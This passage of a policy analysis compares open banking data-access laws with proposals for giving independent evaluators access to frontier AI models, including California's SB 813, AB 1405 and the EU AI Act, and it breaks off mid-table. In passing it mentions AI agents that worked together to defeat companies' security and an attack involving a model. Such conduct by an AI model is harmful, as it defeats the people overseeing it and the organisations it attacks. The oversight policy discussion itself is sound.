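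Developers and evaluators can improve on the default only by trading. Evaluators might accept 15 days if they also received the model's raw reasoning, and developers might prefer that to delaying a release for longer. The body would still be useful, but each side would compare any offer with the default. A default of five days would therefore weaken evaluators in every negotiation, and one that developers could not meet would lead them to sue or lobby the regulator instead of negotiating.

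The regulator would need to know enough to write a default it was willing to enforce. It could start from the lists of model functions and documents published by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, and have its own engineers test which items a developer could safely provide. Without engineers of its own, it would probably have to ask the developers for a draft.

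## How a standard binds developers and what follows a refusal of access

A default of 20 days would help evaluators only if developers had to honour it. Whether they do depends on the legal force that a legislature or regulator gives the standard, and on how quickly someone can act when a developer doesn't comply. Regulators in Britain and Australia have usually made banks provide missing data eventually, but often only after months or years, while an evaluator testing a model before its release has days or weeks.

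### Four grades of legal force

| Grade | A developer that follows the standard | A developer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Can say so in public | Risks criticism |
| Evidence of compliance | Has a point in its favour if a regulator asks whether it met a legal duty | Has to show in another way that it met the duty |
| Presumption of compliance | Has met the duty unless somebody proves otherwise | Has to show in another way that it met the duty |
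| Direct duty | Has done what the law requires on the subjects the standard covers | Has broken the law |

AEF-1 and the White House accord are both voluntary. A law can treat following a standard as evidence that a developer has met a separate legal duty, such as a duty to give evaluators "adequate access", or it can presume that the developer has met it. Either way, the developer may meet the duty without following the standard. A presumption is stronger because the regulator has to disprove it, whereas it can weigh evidence against other facts and still find the access inadequate. California's rule on audits uses the weaker form, evidence, and the EU's presumption of conformity is an example of the stronger one.

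### The American rule: conformity as evidence

The CFPB's *§ 1033.311 Requirements applicable to developer interface* requires a bank's interface for other firms to perform in a "commercially reasonable" way. Paragraph (c)(2)(i) lists three "indicia" (signs) of this. One is whether the interface's performance "conforms to a consensus standard that is applicable to the data ...", meaning a standard from a recognised body such as FDX. The others are how the interface compares with those of similar banks and with the one the bank gives its own customers. Following the standard is therefore good evidence that a bank complies, but the bank could still be found in breach.

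The rule also sets a minimum that no industry body can lower. Each month, a bank must respond properly to at least 99.5% of requests, and an interface that falls below this figure can't count as commercially reasonable. An AI regulator could similarly set a minimum number of days and let the standard-setting body decide the rest.

Under another paragraph, a bank must not unreasonably limit how often a firm may request data, and it must apply any limit without discrimination. Conformity with a consensus standard is again a sign that the limit is reasonable. These limits resemble the daily quotas that constrain evaluators.

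None of this is in force, because of the Kentucky injunction. The first banks would have had to comply by 30 June 2026, according to Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB’s Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking*. The National Law Review reports that the court thought fixed deadlines unreasonable when they depended on standards the industry had yet to produce. An AI law could avoid this objection by counting the deadline from the date the body adopts its standard. Developers would then gain time by delaying adoption, unless a default text applied in the meantime.

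### The Australian Act: a contract nobody signed

Under section 56FA of Australia's Competition and Consumer Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), the Data Standards Chair must make a standard binding if the consumer data rules, which the Treasury develops, require it. Section 56FD then provides that "a contract is taken to be in force" between a bank that holds data and each accredited firm, under which both agree to follow the standard. A bank dealing with 50 accredited firms therefore has 50 contracts containing the same standard, and can't negotiate a weaker one with any firm.

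Section 56FE of the *Competition and Consumer Act 2010*, as reproduced by AustLII, lets either the regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), or "a person aggrieved by the failure" go to court over a breach. A firm that can't get its data can therefore apply to the court itself, without having to persuade the regulator to take up its case. After hearing both sides, the court can direct the company in breach or its directors to comply.

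Evaluators would gain a good deal from a similar law, since its terms would override any they could negotiate. They would first need accreditation, and the contract would bind them too. A developer could sue an evaluator for breaking the standard's security clauses, which partly answers the objection that access is too risky to grant.

The Australian Act also has civil penalties for companies that breach its privacy safeguards. The maximum is the greater of A$10 million and three times the benefit the company gained. If the court can't work out the benefit, it can use 10% of annual turnover instead. A nonprofit with ten employees could not pay A$10 million, so penalties on this scale might drive small evaluators out of the field without making large ones more careful.

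### How breaches come to light

OBIE offers banks a certificate and a set of conformance tests, which send requests to a bank's interface and compare the responses with the specification. European rules normally require banks to keep a fallback route in case their main interface fails, and a bank can use the certificate to support a request to its regulator for an exemption. OBIE lets firms report on their own conduct under its operational guidelines by answering questions, which is cheaper but relies on their honesty.

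A similar tool could check that an evaluator's account can read log-probabilities, switch off a classifier and complete the promised number of runs, but not that the developer had connected the right model. Open banking has a milder version of this problem, because a wrong balance in the right format can pass a test that checks only the format. According to the ACCC's *HSBC pays penalties for alleged breaches of Consumer Data Right rules*, the regulator investigated allegations that HSBC's Australian bank gave out inaccurate credit card balances for more than four months in 2023.

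Published figures can reveal intermittent faults. The American rule would have made banks publish the previous month's response rate every month, according to the text reproduced by FR Tracker. But the rate measures whether the interface works, and a bank can refuse requests without lowering it. A refusal counts as a proper response if it explains why the bank did not fulfil the request, arrives in reasonable time and fits the bank's written policies. The calculation also excludes scheduled maintenance, so a developer under the same rule could take its service down during an evaluator's only week of access and still report a perfect response rate for that month, provided it gave reasonable notice and kept total downtime reasonable.

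The 99.5% floor set for banks would also be too low for AI agents. An agent might make 50 requests in a single run. If each request fails independently 0.5% of the time, only 78% of runs finish without a failed request, and the evaluator has to repeat the others or write software that retries automatically.

Complaints work well when people can see what they are missing. In Australia, businesses told the ACCC that they could not share their account data, and the regulator acted against Commonwealth Bank. In Britain, banks reported some breaches themselves. Financial Institutions News (2024) reports that Santander admitted letting open banking information go out of date and, in some cases, not publishing it at all. The longest of these breaches lasted seven years, although the missing information was meant to be public. Barclays reported a separate breach involving customers' transaction histories,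 but missed the reporting deadline.

Independent monitoring can find problems that nobody reports. In 2019 the CMA made the slowest banks hire outside professionals to check their plans and follow their progress. OBIE's successor would monitor banks' interfaces and inform the FCA. Respondents to a consultation on it pointed out that if a bank's fees depend on how much other firms use its interface, the bank has a reason to under-report or limit that use. An AI body that charged developers by the amount of access they gave would create the same incentive.

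### Enforcement against banks

The CMA has relied on public letters and on legally binding directions, which it can enforce in court. Its record of the open banking case lists no fines. The ACCC can issue an infringement notice with a fixed penalty when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a company broke certain rules. A company that pays the penalty does not admit the breach.

| Date | Bank | Conduct | Sanction |
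|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Six of the nine British banks | Told the CMA they would miss the January 2018 deadline for sharing some customer data | Directions with a timetable and progress reports |
| April 2019 | Five of the nine | Late with features for mobile apps | Directions; outside monitoring for the slowest |
| June 2023 | AIB and Bank of Ireland | Late with variable recurring payments for sweeping | Public letters; the banks volunteered extra reports |
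| August 2024 | Santander | Public information out of date or missing | No further action, since it had reported the breach and was improving its controls |
| For conduct in early 2023 | HSBC Australia | Allegedly incomplete mortgage rates and inaccurate card balances | A$33,000 |
| June 2025 | National Australia Bank | Allegedly missing or inaccurate credit limits in four responses | A$751,200 |
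| December 2025 | Commonwealth Bank | Allegedly failed to enable sharing for some business accounts | A$792,000, a deadline for enabling the remaining accounts, and redress |

The British directions took very different lengths of time to work. The CMA lifted those on Royal Bank of Scotland in February 2018, ten weeks after issuing them. Santander's stayed in place until September 2021 because of its subsidiary Cater Allen, and Bank of Ireland's 2019 directions lasted more than four years. A late interface was still useful to customers from then on. Carter, a reporter for the news site DIGIT, reports 35 public letters, five sets of directions and more than £47 million in refunds in the order's first seven years. But the order also covers matters such as overdraft charges, so these totals don't show how well the CMA enforced open banking.

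Australia has fined banks for alleged breaches of its open banking rules since July 2022, when Bank of Queensland paid A$133,200 under the first notice (Bragg, 2022, *Aussie bank pays penalty for alleged breach of open banking rules*). The amounts depend mainly on the number of notices. National Australia Bank paid A$187,800 for each of its four notices, the rate for a listed company at the time (ACCC, *National Australia Bank pays $751,200 in penalties for alleged breaches*). That rate has since risen to A$198,000. HSBC paid A$16,500 per notice, a tenth of what a listed company would have paid, because its Australian bank isn't listed. That distinction would make little sense for AI, where a very large developer may be privately owned. If one refused evaluation led to one notice, a developer could treat A$198,000 as the price of releasing on time.

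The case against Commonwealth Bank came closest to repairing the harm. The ACCC's *Commonwealth Bank pays penalties and offers redress for alleged breaches* says the bank agreed to compensate affected business customers and to provide redress to the accredited firms that could not access the data. But the bank's duty to share business account data had begun in November 2021, four years before the penalty reported in Cyber Daily's *CommBank fined $792k over breaches of Consumer Data Right Rules* (2025).

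In an Australian case described in Sparke Helmore's *Privacy and consumer data rights*, the Commissioner also held Regional Australia Bank responsible for a contractor's failings. The Commissioner treated the contractor as the bank's agent, although the standard contract said otherwise and the bank did not know about the failings. Under the same approach, a developer could not excuse a slow or faulty service by blaming the company that hosts its models.

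### A throttled model, three days before release

Suppose an access standard entitles evaluators to 20 business days of access before a release, with 150 runs a day. A developer opens the evaluator's account on a Tuesday, limits it to 50 runs a day, and plans to release the model on Friday. The developer says a larger quota would help anyone who broke into the account work out how the model is built. The evaluator gets 150 runs instead of 3,000, and its chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs falls from 95% to 14%.

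What follows a refusal of access depends on the standard's legal force. For the middle grades of legal force, we assume that a law requires adequate access and a regulator enforces it. For the direct duty, we assume a law copied from Australia's.

| Grade | Who may complain | Who judges the security reason | How fast | What the evaluator gets before Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The evaluator, to the developer | The developer | When it chooses | Whatever the developer concedes |
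| Evidence of compliance | The evaluator, to the regulator | The regulator, and a court if either side challenges it | No deadline unless the law sets one | Probably nothing |
| Presumption of compliance | The evaluator, to the regulator | The regulator, and a court if either side challenges it | No deadline unless the law sets one | Probably nothing |
| Direct duty | The regulator or an accredited evaluator, to a court | The court | After hearing both sides, with no fixed deadline | An order, if the court acts within three days |

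If the standard is voluntary, the evaluator can refuse to take part or tell readers how little time it had, as SecureBio did with Astra. An evaluator on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers would need Anthropic's approval to publish even that information.

Where the standard serves as evidence, the developer can't claim to have followed it but hasn't necessarily broken the law. A regulator using the American indicia would look at what other developers provide and how many requests this developer's paying customers can make. If customers can send thousands a day to a similar model, a limit of 50 runs looks hard to justify. The developer might reply that customers don't receive log-probabilities, which reveal more about the model with every request. That concern is fair, but the developer could address it by switching off the log-probabilities and lifting the limit. A regulator with engineers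 who understood the system could reach this answer in an afternoon, but would probably need weeks to make a formal decision that would survive an appeal.

A presumption makes no difference here because the developer fell short of the standard and can't rely on it. It would matter if the developer had provided all 20 days and 150 runs a day, but the evaluator still thought this too little for a model with unusual abilities. The regulator would then have to prove that the access was inadequate. A presumption mainly protects developers that comply, so it does the most harm when the standard is weak. If the standard let developers shorten the period for "security reasons" without evidence, the developer in this case could claim the presumption after giving three days.

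Under a direct duty, the evaluator could ask the court on Tuesday afternoon to enforce the standard. But 20 business days of testing cannot fit into three, so an order to comply would in effect postpone the release by about four weeks. A judge who had first heard the contested security claim that week might well hesitate to order such a delay. The court could instead lift the limit on runs, which would give the evaluator at most 450 runs by Friday and a 36% chance of seeing the failure.

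### A faster procedure

The same Australian Act sets shorter deadlines in a scheme that gives independent garages access to manufacturers' repair information. Once a garage pays or offers to pay, the supplier must immediately provide any information it has readily available. If the information concerns a car's security or hazardous systems, the supplier can first check the garage's staff, and has two business days after receiving the details it needs. In other cases it has five business days, or longer if both sides agree. A supplier that misses these deadlines risks a penalty of up to A$10 million.

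The scheme also sets security conditions that a garage can meet. The supplier considers listed facts about the people who will use the information, such as their qualifications and a criminal records check, and the garage declares that the car's owner has authorised the work. An AI standard could likewise list what an evaluator must prove before receiving an account, so that a developer could not raise a new security objection in the last week. However, the scheme excludes trade secrets and source code. A similar exclusion for AI could remove much of the white-box access that evaluators want.

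Even the two-day deadline would come too late in the hypothetical case. If the evaluator sent its staff's details on Tuesday, the developer could wait until the end of Thursday to provide the full quota. To protect the evaluation, the law would have to bar developers from releasing a model until the evaluator had had its 20 days. Developers would then have a reason to open accounts and settle security questions early, because any delay would postpone their own release. The regulator would need power to waive this rule, for instance when the new model fixes a dangerous flaw in the old one.

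Suppliers of repair information must also report the terms of each supply to an official scheme adviser within two business days. The adviser helps arrange mediation of disputes. If AI developers had to report terms as soon as they opened an account, the regulator would learn of the three days and the 50-run limit without a complaint. This would help evaluators who don't complain because they want the developer to invite them back.

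### Refusals that an evaluator can't see

In the hypothetical case, the evaluator at least knows what it didn't get. A bank customer nearly always knows this too, because he knows which accounts he has and can compare an app's figures with his own statement. Many apps also send requests to the same bank every day, so a fault that affects one is likely to affect others. Australia's whole system handled about 582 million consumer data requests in the second half of 2024.

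An evaluator may not know which versions of a model the developer has trained, which of them its staff use, or what records its agents have left. METR and Redwood noticed the gaps in the Hugging Face records because they already had enough transcripts to see that others were missing. If OpenAI had withheld a whole category of records, the evaluators might have had nothing to compare. An evaluator can't request a checkpoint it has never heard of, so the developer has no request to refuse, and a published response rate would stay at 100%.

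A developer could also appear to grant a request while providing a weaker model. It might connect the evaluator to an older checkpoint or give the model less computing power for reasoning, which would make the answers worse without producing an error message. The evaluator could repeat its tests on the public version after release. Much better results would suggest that the evaluator had been given a weaker model, but the developer might truthfully say that it had improved the model in the final week before release.

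The standard could require developers to keep a register of model versions and categories of records, including those used only inside the company, and have a senior executive sign it. Evaluators could then request items by name and cite the version's identifier in their reports. Leaving an item off the register would be a breach, whereas today a developer breaks no rule by not mentioning a checkpoint that evaluators don't know about. The regulator's engineers could compare the register with the developer's records of computing use, and the developer would have to explain any large training run that appeared only in the computing records. Small runs and deleted transcripts would be much harder to find this way. An employee might be the only person able to report that a run or transcript was missing, and after the dismissals at OpenAI, would want legal protection before telling an evaluator.

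## California and other American laws on AI evaluators

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate expert auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors. Neither law requires developers to give evaluators access, so an evaluator could not go to court over a California developer's 50-run limit. A report that the state published in November recommends compulsory evaluation, but it isn't binding.

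SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents to the state. An earlier version of the bill would also have required independent audits from 2030. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns.

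### SB 813 before September 2026

The first version of SB 813 would have come close to recognising private standard-setting bodies. According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have had to submit a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control. Designated bodies would have set their own requirements for AI models, certified models that met them and decertified models that did not.

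If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the person suing would have had to prove otherwise. With several organisations to choose from, developers would have had a reason to pick the most lenient. The attorney general could have limited this by setting conflict-of-interest rules and minimum requirements for the plans.

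The next version dropped the presumption and had a new state commission designate the private organisations, now called independent verification organisations (IVOs). By June 2026 the commission was to write the standards itself.

| Version | Who sets the standards | Who assesses AI systems | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Private organisations that the attorney general designates | The same organisations | Presumption that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care |
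| Second | IVOs, through the plans they submit to a state commission | IVOs | No presumption |
| June 2026 | A seven-member state commission | Auditors, with IVOs for the more demanding standards | No liability solely for failing to meet a standard |
| Signed in September 2026 | No new author; a state agency identifies existing standards | IVOs and other auditors, if a company hires them | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

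The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) analyses the June version of the bill. The governor would have appointed five of the commission's seven members: one from a larger AI company, one from a smaller one, an academic who had researched AI safety, and representatives of civil society and of workers. The attorney general and the president of the state's accountancy board, or people they chose, would have held the other two seats. No seat was reserved for evaluators. The companies, with two votes, would have needed two allies to win or block a simple majority.

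One objection to the commission was that it had too few experts, and indeed only the academic's seat required experience of AI safety research. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, had promised standards created by "independent, third-party experts and academics". The commission's members could have relied on others for the drafting, because it had to set up working groups and let independent experts submit standards for it to evaluate. But the members would still have had to notice when a submission left something out.

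The commission would have written two kinds of standard. A minimum compliance standard would have covered whether an AI system met California law, and an advanced safety standard would have covered whether it went substantially further. The criteria for the advanced kind covered the system's risks, the precautions against them and the developer's internal rules, but not the access an auditor should have. An auditor might therefore have had a detailed standard for judging a model's safeguards but no right to examine them.

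The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the bill. Technology trade associations opposed the June version, while AI safety groups supported it. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7, and it accepted the narrower final version by 37 to 0. The final version evidently met less opposition, though the seven senators may have objected to something other than the commission.

### What the signed law asks of the state

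The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. By 1 January 2028 the agency must decide how auditors apply to become IVOs, what criteria they must meet and how they can lose that status.

In developing its criteria, the agency must "identify and consider" existing standards and best practices from governments, standards bodies, auditors and AI companies. It doesn't have to write a standard for AI systems or for access to them. It could consider both AEF-1, which sets a minimum of 20 business days, and the Frontier Model Forum's report, which sets no minimum. The law has no rule for choosing between them.

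An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency then has to consider at least four things:

- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable measures for doing so;
- whether it has people with enough technical expertise;
- whether it manages conflicts of interest, including financial ones;
- whether it is independent of the company it assesses, with no "operational or management dependence" on it.

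An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but it may not accept terms that make the payment or its amount depend on the result.

The agency must also have procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The final text adds cybersecurity lapses to the June list. This could help evaluators as well as developers, because a developer would find it harder to refuse an IVO on security grounds if the state had checked the IVO's security and could remove it for lapses. The law doesn't settle whether an audit still counts if the IVO later loses its designation.

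Working groups will advise the agency on standards and criteria. They must include AI safety experts and "engineers from AI companies that are competitors". The June version required working groups but didn't say who should be in them. SB 813 has no rule on balance within the groups and gives them no vote. If the engineers and a safety expert disagreed about whether developers could safely show outsiders a model's raw reasoning, the agency would decide whom to believe. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature, so lawmakers could at least see the disagreement.

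Starting one year after its designation, each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding. It may redact trade secrets and security information if it describes the redactions and keeps the originals for five years. The report doesn't have to include what the IVO found at any company or how much access it received. Adding the number of days of access, the versions tested and any requests refused would take little work and could show lawmakers whether voluntary access was working.

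### A voluntary audit and its value in court

SB 813 states that it doesn't require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing or releasing an AI system. If a developer hires an IVO, their contract determines which models and documents the IVO can see. Designation may make an evaluator more attractive to hire, but it doesn't give the evaluator a right to access a developer's systems.

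The law gives developers one incentive to have their AI systems audited. If someone sues over harm from a system, an audit of that system under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This is weaker than the presumption in the first version. A person whose data an AI agent had deleted, for example, would not have to overcome a presumption, and the court could weigh the audit with the other evidence.

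Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but notes that the phrase's exact meaning is unclear. The wording is neutral, so an audit might also help the injured person. If the auditor had warned that a safeguard was failing and the developer released the model anyway, the auditor's report could be that person's best evidence. A developer with doubts about a model might therefore avoid an audit or ask for a narrow one.

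The clause depends on whether the audit followed an identified standard, not on how well the model did or, directly, on how much the auditor saw. Under a standard with no minimum access, a developer could give an IVO four days with the public product and still cite the audit in court. The injured person could respond by showing how little an auditor can learn in four days, and the court could give the audit less weight.

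The agency could strengthen this incentive without a new law by identifying a standard that includes access conditions. If the standard required 20 business days of access and a version of the model without safety training, an audit of a developer that provided less would not be "in accordance with" it. This indirect way of adopting an access standard would influence only developers that expected to be sued and thought an audit would help them.

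### The registry and its deadlines

AB 1405 prohibits anyone from offering or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 without registering with the Government Operations Agency. Becoming an IVO, by contrast, is optional.

Mondaq's summary sets out the main rules. An auditor registers by listing the state laws it audits against, its qualifications and its operating procedures. It must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. It can't take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it can't evaluate its own earlier work. It can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Each report must state its limitations, which gives an evaluator a good place to record any access it lacked.

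These rules could affect existing arrangements. If Faculty wanted to conduct a covered audit at Anthropic, the agency might have to decide whether the partnership between Faculty's parent company and Anthropic would impair Faculty's objectivity. AB 1405 lets the agency investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

Much of what AI evaluators do may fall outside the law's scope. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires would probably qualify. SecureBio's tests of what Astra could do in biology might not, because they examined the model's abilities rather than the company's controls. An evaluator could do important work in California without registering, and registration would not oblige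 a developer to accept an auditor.

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brought forward several deadlines. The order cites incidents in which AI agents worked together to defeat companies' security.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | Recommendations on stronger AI safety laws |
| 1 May 2027 | Application requirements, criteria and suspension procedures for IVOs, eight months before SB 813's own deadline |
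| 1 May or 1 December 2027 | Opening of the auditor registry; Mondaq gives both dates |
| 1 January 2029 | Registration becomes compulsory for covered audits |

Even the later registry date would leave auditors 13 months to register. The date for IVOs matters more to evaluators, because nobody can show that they meet the agency's criteria until it publishes them.

### Developers as clients

Under SB 813 the developer remains the IVO's client. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to protect humans from AI* (Johnson, 2026) describes evaluators as professionals who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them. The ban on fees that depend on results stops a developer from paying a bonus for a good report, but not from hiring a different evaluator next time.

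The loss could be large in such a small market. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of their most basic audit at up to $600,000. An IVO that carried out one a year for each of five developers at that price would earn $3 million, and would lose a fifth of it if one developer left. The IVO's managers could think about this while editing a report, even if no contract mentioned it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR takes no fees from those companies, so a ban on fees would not remove the pressure.

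Evaluators can also depend on a developer for the resources they need. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

The agency will have to decide whether an arrangement like this is "operational dependence". If it is, METR might not qualify as an IVO for the most thorough outside investigation of an AI incident so far. If it isn't, a developer could supply most of what an IVO needs and withdraw it when the developer no longer liked the work. The agency could instead accept credits that the developer promises in writing for a fixed period and can't withdraw. An IVO could also buy its own computing and include the cost in its fee, since the law allows payment at market rates.

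### The report of November 2026

Newsom's order asked for advice on going further. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, the options included placing an IVO inside each leading AI company and having IVOs verify the safety documents that companies file. In response, the Government Operations Agency worked with four outside experts and the state's emergency services office to prepare an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it published on 18 November.

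The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main proposal. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. This would cover models used only by a developer's own staff.

The report also proposes that the state license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise. Under SB 813, designation is an optional qualification. With compulsory testing, only licensed evaluators could do the work that every large developer had to commission, so gaining or losing a licence would matter far more to an evaluator than gaining or losing designation.

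In the terms used for other industries, the state would be the regulator, the standard-setting body and the accreditor of evaluators. Developers could not block a baseline standard by voting against it. But under the report's proposal, the state would refer to national and international standards. If developers had shaped those standards, their wording could enter California's rules without passing through the state's working groups.

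The summaries don't describe the access that companies would have to give. A law that required independent testing without specifying that access would reopen the argument about what counts as "adequate". The legislature could prevent this by setting a minimum number of days in the statute and requiring the state to maintain a longer, up-to-date list of model functions and documents.

CalMatters reports that the panel also asked the state to consider having officials, rather than companies, choose the auditor for each evaluation. A developer could then not punish a critical report by switching to another auditor. But assignment would work poorly with too few IVOs. Suppose the state had six IVOs for five developers, and one was unsuitable for every job because its parent company sold the developers' products. The other five would be just enough if none had a conflict with its assigned developer.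 If companies also insisted that nobody embedded with one developer could work at another, the state would have no replacement when an IVO lost its licence.

The report leaves open who should pay evaluators and who should choose them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, called this "an encouraging sign" in *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of comments. The Governor of California's office gathered them to promote the report, so they are a poor guide to the objections. Bullock's point is reasonable, since the legislature can compare ways of paying before it commits to one. But developers influence evaluators most through payment and selection, so a law that didn't settle both would leave much of the present arrangement in place.

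The report proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing service that SB 53 planned for AI research and safety testing. At a hypothetical rate of 10%, twenty audits at $600,000 each would raise $1.2 million a year, three times the value of the credits METR used in one investigation. Evaluators could use public computing to run their own grading software and analyse records, but they would still need the developer's servers to test a model whose weights are secret. The surcharge makes sense only if audits are compulsory, because otherwise it would discourage companies from buying them.

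Several other proposals would make it easier to discover that a developer had withheld something. Developers would disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, so an evaluator could ask about work the developer hadn't mentioned. They would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Existing whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The statute would also have to make clear whether staff who work with evaluators are protected when they tell an evaluator about a missing record, or only when they tell the authorities.

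AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of AI companies, supported combining state standards with independent verification. It wants IVOs to prioritise recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The report proposes giving the state power to limit this practice. To check compliance with a limit, an IVO would need records of computing use and internal projects, which testing through an API could not replace.

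### A developer's proposal for an access clause

Anthropic has published a more specific idea of what a law could require. In June 2026 it proposed that developers of advanced AI hire at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law taking effect. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes the terms:

- The evaluator would receive the developer's latest risk report and system cards (documents describing a model's abilities and risks) without redactions.
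- It would have access to the developer's most capable models.
- It could ask relevant questions about models, risks and safeguards, and receive "reasonable responses".
- It would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims and whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate.

This would give evaluators a legal claim to documents, which SB 813 doesn't. But it falls well short of the lists that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues drew up. The quoted terms don't specify a number of days or mention checkpoints, log-probabilities or a model version without safety training. A developer and an evaluator could disagree about what a "reasonable" response was, much as they now disagree about sufficient access.

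The proposal is stronger on publication. Evaluators should generally be free to publish, even about how the developer behaved during the review, as long as they don't disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size. A legal right to publish would have spared evaluators the negotiations over editorial control that Reuters reported in October. Anthropic may find it easier to support such a rule for the whole industry than to adopt it alone, because its competitors would have to reveal as much as it did.

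### Bills for a new legislature

No bill based on the November report had become law by early December. Wiblin supports the plan in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, but stresses that its recommendations still have to go through the legislature, which returns on 7 December. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report but did not name them. McNerney has proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development.

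Newsom also planned another executive order so that agencies could start preparing for laws he expected to pass within months. An order can speed up a state agency, as the September one did, but Newsom is still relying on the legislature to make evaluation compulsory. He would like a special session, because laws passed in one could take effect immediately. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds him as governor in January, will probably decide whether to call one. Becerra has called the report "a starting point" and promised to move quickly on standards and independent verification.

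California lawmakers have twice chosen not to require audits, first by removing them from SB 53 and then by passing SB 813 as a voluntary law. They will have to reconsider that choice, and the incidents of 2026 have strengthened the case for a requirement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Its authors include Conrad Stosz of Transluce and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic. Their knowledge is valuable, but Transluce could gain work from such a change and Anthropic would have to comply with it. Because so few people work in the field, the state will struggle to find experienced advisers without such an interest.

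### Other states and Congress

Virginia has taken a smaller step with HB 797, a 2026 law that required the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible and what effect it would have, and to report by 1 November 2026. Under that framework, IVOs would assess whether AI models followed best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage, the same kinds of harm that the first version of SB 813 covered. The final version of HB 797 passed the Virginia Senate 40–0 and the House 84–14, according to PRIA, which tracks legislation. A study is easy to support, so the votes are weak evidence of how many lawmakers would back compulsory access.

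Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have laws similar to SB 53. This partly supports the objection that state laws fragment the rules for companies that operate nationwide. If California and New York each required 20 days of testing by an evaluator it had approved, a developer might have to host two evaluations of the same model, and the few available evaluators would spend time repeating each other's work.

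SB 813 partly answers this objection. The agency must align its criteria with existing audit frameworks where practicable, and reduce duplication by accepting audits prepared for similar requirements if they also meet its own. States could do the same for access. If one state required 15 days of access and another 20, a single 20-day evaluation could satisfy both, provided that each accepted the other's evaluators. But the agency would have to check what an audit covered before accepting it. Mondaq mentions audits under ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, as possible candidates, but a company could have excellent management procedures without anyone having tested its model for dangerous abilities.

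A federal law could replace the state rules with one set. Newsom wants "robust, national regulations" alongside action by every other level of government, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The benefit to evaluators would depend on the law's terms. If it overrode state laws but left access voluntary, it would end the fragmentation but prevent California from adopting a stronger rule. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override the state soon and considers a court challenge the greater risk. The injunction against the American open banking rule shows how much damage such a challenge can do, although the legal questions would be different.

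Companies will choose auditors without waiting for the states. Signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Their deadline is four months before California has to publish its criteria for IVOs.

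## The European Union's rules on access for evaluation

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026. But the Act lets developers do the testing themselves, and it sets no general terms for giving outside evaluators access. Those terms can come from a voluntary code, a technical standard or a demand by the Commission for access to a particular model.

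| Route | Who writes the terms | Legal effect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Independent experts whom the Commission appointed | Helps a signatory show that it complies with the Act | In use |
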